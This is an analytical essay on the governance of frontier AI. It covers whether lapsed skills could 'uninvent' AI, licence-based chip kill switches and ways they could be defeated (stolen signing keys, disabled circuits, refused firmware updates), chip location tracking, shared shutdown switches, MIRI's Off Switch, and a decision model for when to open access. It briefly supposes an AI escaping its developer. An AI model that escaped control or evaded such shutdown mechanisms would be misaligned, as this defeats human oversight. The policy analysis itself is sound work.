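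Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment that seems to count against the argument that lost skills would hinder a new nuclear weapons programme. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they did not have to build it, and tacit knowledge matters most in building. The argument still supports a fairly modest claim, that lost skills would slow a new programme, perhaps for long enough that inspectors would notice it, provided that governments also controlled the uranium and plutonium. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) develops the idea further and argues that lasting disarmament means "unmaking" the whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

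Little of this applies to a finished AI model. Unlike a warhead, which ages and needs people who understand it, a copy of a model's weights doesn't decay, and people who could never have trained the model can run it. Training a new frontier model does take practical skill, but engineers write much of that skill into code, which others can copy.

AI could also replace the missing skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that general-purpose systems can already supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually gain in a laboratory, for example by helping to troubleshoot over live video. AI seems to help most with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices who had only the internet, and suggests that the benefit for physical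 laboratory work may be much smaller. AI research is done almost entirely on computers, so it is the kind of work in which AI could most easily replace lost skills.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tests something close to this by training a system called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers without a record of the steps that led to the originals. The paper's examples of Faraday improving its work as it goes show the best of eight attempts at each task, so they make it look better than it usually is. But a better system of this kind could recover a lapsed training method from an old paper. The case for uninvention is stronger for advanced chips, because making them still depends on specialised factories and experienced engineers.

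Letting skills lapse could also make resuming later more dangerous. American weapons designers stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Some told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people had come to trust their computer models more during that time, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected many weapons. Safety researchers who spent years without a frontier model to study might become overconfident in the same way.

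### Chips that need permission to run

If governments can't recall weights or knowledge, they may still be able to stop the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords, each allowing a chip to do a set amount of computing. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button" because an authority could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licences, even for chips already in use.

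The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Manufacturers would put thousands of small security circuits into each chip, and each circuit would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work. It would operate as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
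3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops doing its part.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection. Each control circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100. To unlock a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the parts they control.

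Stealing the keys that sign the licences would probably be easier. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, so the authority would also need backups in several places.

Chips already in use do not have these circuits. Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would put the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. He wanted it to be deployable within a year, ideally through an update to chips already sold. But he accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it, and an owner who expected a shutdown could refuse the update. An exclusive project should therefore get the locks into new chips several years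 before it opens anything it might want to close again.

Finding chips is easier than switching them off. Trusted servers can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with GPS, video inspections and others, as one of them told Tavenner. They judged only timed signals and physical inspections good enough to use. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signals did.

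The American Chip Security Act would require some way to check where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating the bill in November. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could also choose "periodic" inspections, which may give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrives.

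### Shared switches and how governments could abuse them

Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, but does not specify how many of them would have to agree to a shutdown. If one were enough, mistakes and threats would be a serious problem. Suppose each founder independently has a 2 per cent chance a year of shutting the project down for a bad reason. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 per cent. If any three had to act together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be less than 0.1 per cent. Requiring all nine would make a wrongful shutdown very unlikely, but the United States could then block a justified one.

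Chip licences that expire unless renewed would make shutdown the default, much as snapback made the return of sanctions the default. If two-thirds of the nine founders had to sign each renewal, any four could stop the chips by not signing. This would make it harder for a powerful member to keep the chips running, but it would also let four members demand concessions from the rest in exchange for their signatures.

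Monitoring data centres would allow a more selective response. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find chips and then monitor them. Inspectors would check whether a facility was running existing models or training new ones, so they could stop the training without cutting off hospitals that use the existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

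MIRI combines all of this in what it calls an Off Switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide whenever governments decide to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that governments build it before they agree on whether to use it. They could use it first to respond to an emergency, such as an AI that had escaped its developer, then to pause for months or years, and finally to keep a moratorium in place for much longer. The document lists about 400 research questions, including how to design the switch in detail.

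| Means | State in late 2026 | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Usable, according to CSET; no American requirement yet | Mapping a rival's data centres in order to attack them |
| Licences in firmware | Published design | Cutting off a company or country over an unrelated dispute |
| Licences in the chip's circuits | Published design for future chips | The same, but harder for the victim to get around |
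| Monitored data centres | Draft agreement | Stealing trade secrets or spying on users |
| Shared kill switches | Brief proposal | Blackmail by a member |
| MIRI's Off Switch | Research agenda | Halting everyone else's AI while secretly continuing one's own |

Most of these systems exist only on paper, so a government that opened frontier AI development today could reliably close little besides hosted access. Once it built them, abuse would become the greater worry, because it could use them to stop a political opponent's business as well as a reckless developer.

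### The value of waiting

Economists studied a similar problem in environmental policy in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when a government should make a change it can't undo, such as building on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. If the government waits instead of building in the first period, it learns more about the costs and benefits and can still build in the second. Someone who chooses after learning can do at least as well on average as someone who must choose before. The difference is called quasi-option value, and the OECD explains that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

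The same reasoning applies to opening AI development. Let *B* be the benefit of opening now and *b* the cost of delay. The chance that opening is dangerous is *p*, and *L* is the loss if it is. Recall would prevent a share *r* of that loss, and waiting has a chance *d* of revealing the danger, in which case the project stays closed and gets nothing. Then:

value of opening now = *B* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

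value of waiting = (1 − *p*)(*B* − *b*) + *p*(1 − *d*)(*B* − *b* − (1 − *r*)*L*)

Take *B* = 100, *b* = 10, *p* = 0.1, *L* = 500 and *d* = 0.6. The numbers are illustrative.

| Share of the loss that recall prevents (*r*) | Opening now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 64.6 |
| 0.49 | about 74 | about 74 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 80.6 |

When recall is impossible, waiting loses 10 but gives the project a 6 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.6) of avoiding a net loss of 410. That chance is worth 24.6, so waiting has a net benefit of 14.6. When recall prevents 80 per cent of the loss, waiting avoids too little to justify the delay. Under this model, it is therefore better to open hosted access early and publish weights late, even if the two are equally likely to prove dangerous.

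The result also depends heavily on learning. If *d* is only 0.2, waiting is worth 48.2 at *r* = 0, slightly less than opening at once. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. For AI, some of the most important information may come only from outside use, so a project that just waits might learn very little.

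A small trial could help. Suppose the project opens to a tenth of the eventual users, risks a tenth of the loss, and raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.6 by observing the results. The trial adds an expected loss of 5, which leaves 59.6 even without counting its benefits. This is better than either opening fully or waiting without a trial. The trial works only if the damage is roughly proportional to the number of users, which would not be true of a model that could escape or help one person start a pandemic.

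### Slow detection

A recall can prevent only harm that has not yet happened. Suppose the harm from a bad opening would spread evenly over 24 months, and a recall could stop 90 per cent of the remaining harm from hosted access but only 20 per cent of that from published weights, for example by switching off some of the chips that run them. The table gives *r* for each, with the better choice under the earlier numbers.

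| Time from opening to recall | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.86, open now | 0.19, wait |
| 6 months | 0.68, open now | 0.15, wait |
| 12 months | 0.45, wait | 0.10, wait |

Opening hosted access stops being the better choice if recall takes more than about 11 months. Recall time includes noticing the harm, agreeing on its cause and overcoming any legal challenge, as well as the few hours needed to shut off the model. Releasing the weights would not be the better choice even if they could be recalled immediately.

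Real harm may not be spread evenly over time. If thieves copied the most useful material in the first week, a recall after a month would do much less than the table implies. Officials may also not know how much they are missing. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that the total number of smuggled chips depends on whether 50 or 90 per cent of the smuggling is hidden, and nobody knows which is closer. A project that doesn't know its detection rate should assume a low value of *r*, at least until it has run drills.

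### Risks of staying closed

In the model, delay does a fixed amount of harm and the closed project is otherwise safe. But Forethought worries about the abuse of power, and also that bureaucracy could make an international project incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies fragmentation, exclusion and capture as consequences of restricting access to frontier models.

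At *r* = 0, waiting was ahead by 14.6, so a small extra risk from staying closed would make opening the better choice. For example, a 3 per cent chance of a disaster with the same loss of 500 would add an expected loss of 15. Only risk that opening would remove should count, because a project that has misused its power might go on doing so after it had competitors.

The case for waiting also weakens with each delay. Suppose recall is impossible and the first delay reveals no danger. The chance that opening is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 4.3 per cent, and the remaining benefit falls to 90. If a second delay would be just as informative and reduce the benefit by another 10, waiting again is worth 69.4 and opening 68.7. If the second delay also reveals no danger, opening is better than waiting again by more than 5. These figures exclude the risks of a closed phase. If the second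 delay added a 0.2 per cent chance of losing 500, opening after the first delay would be better.
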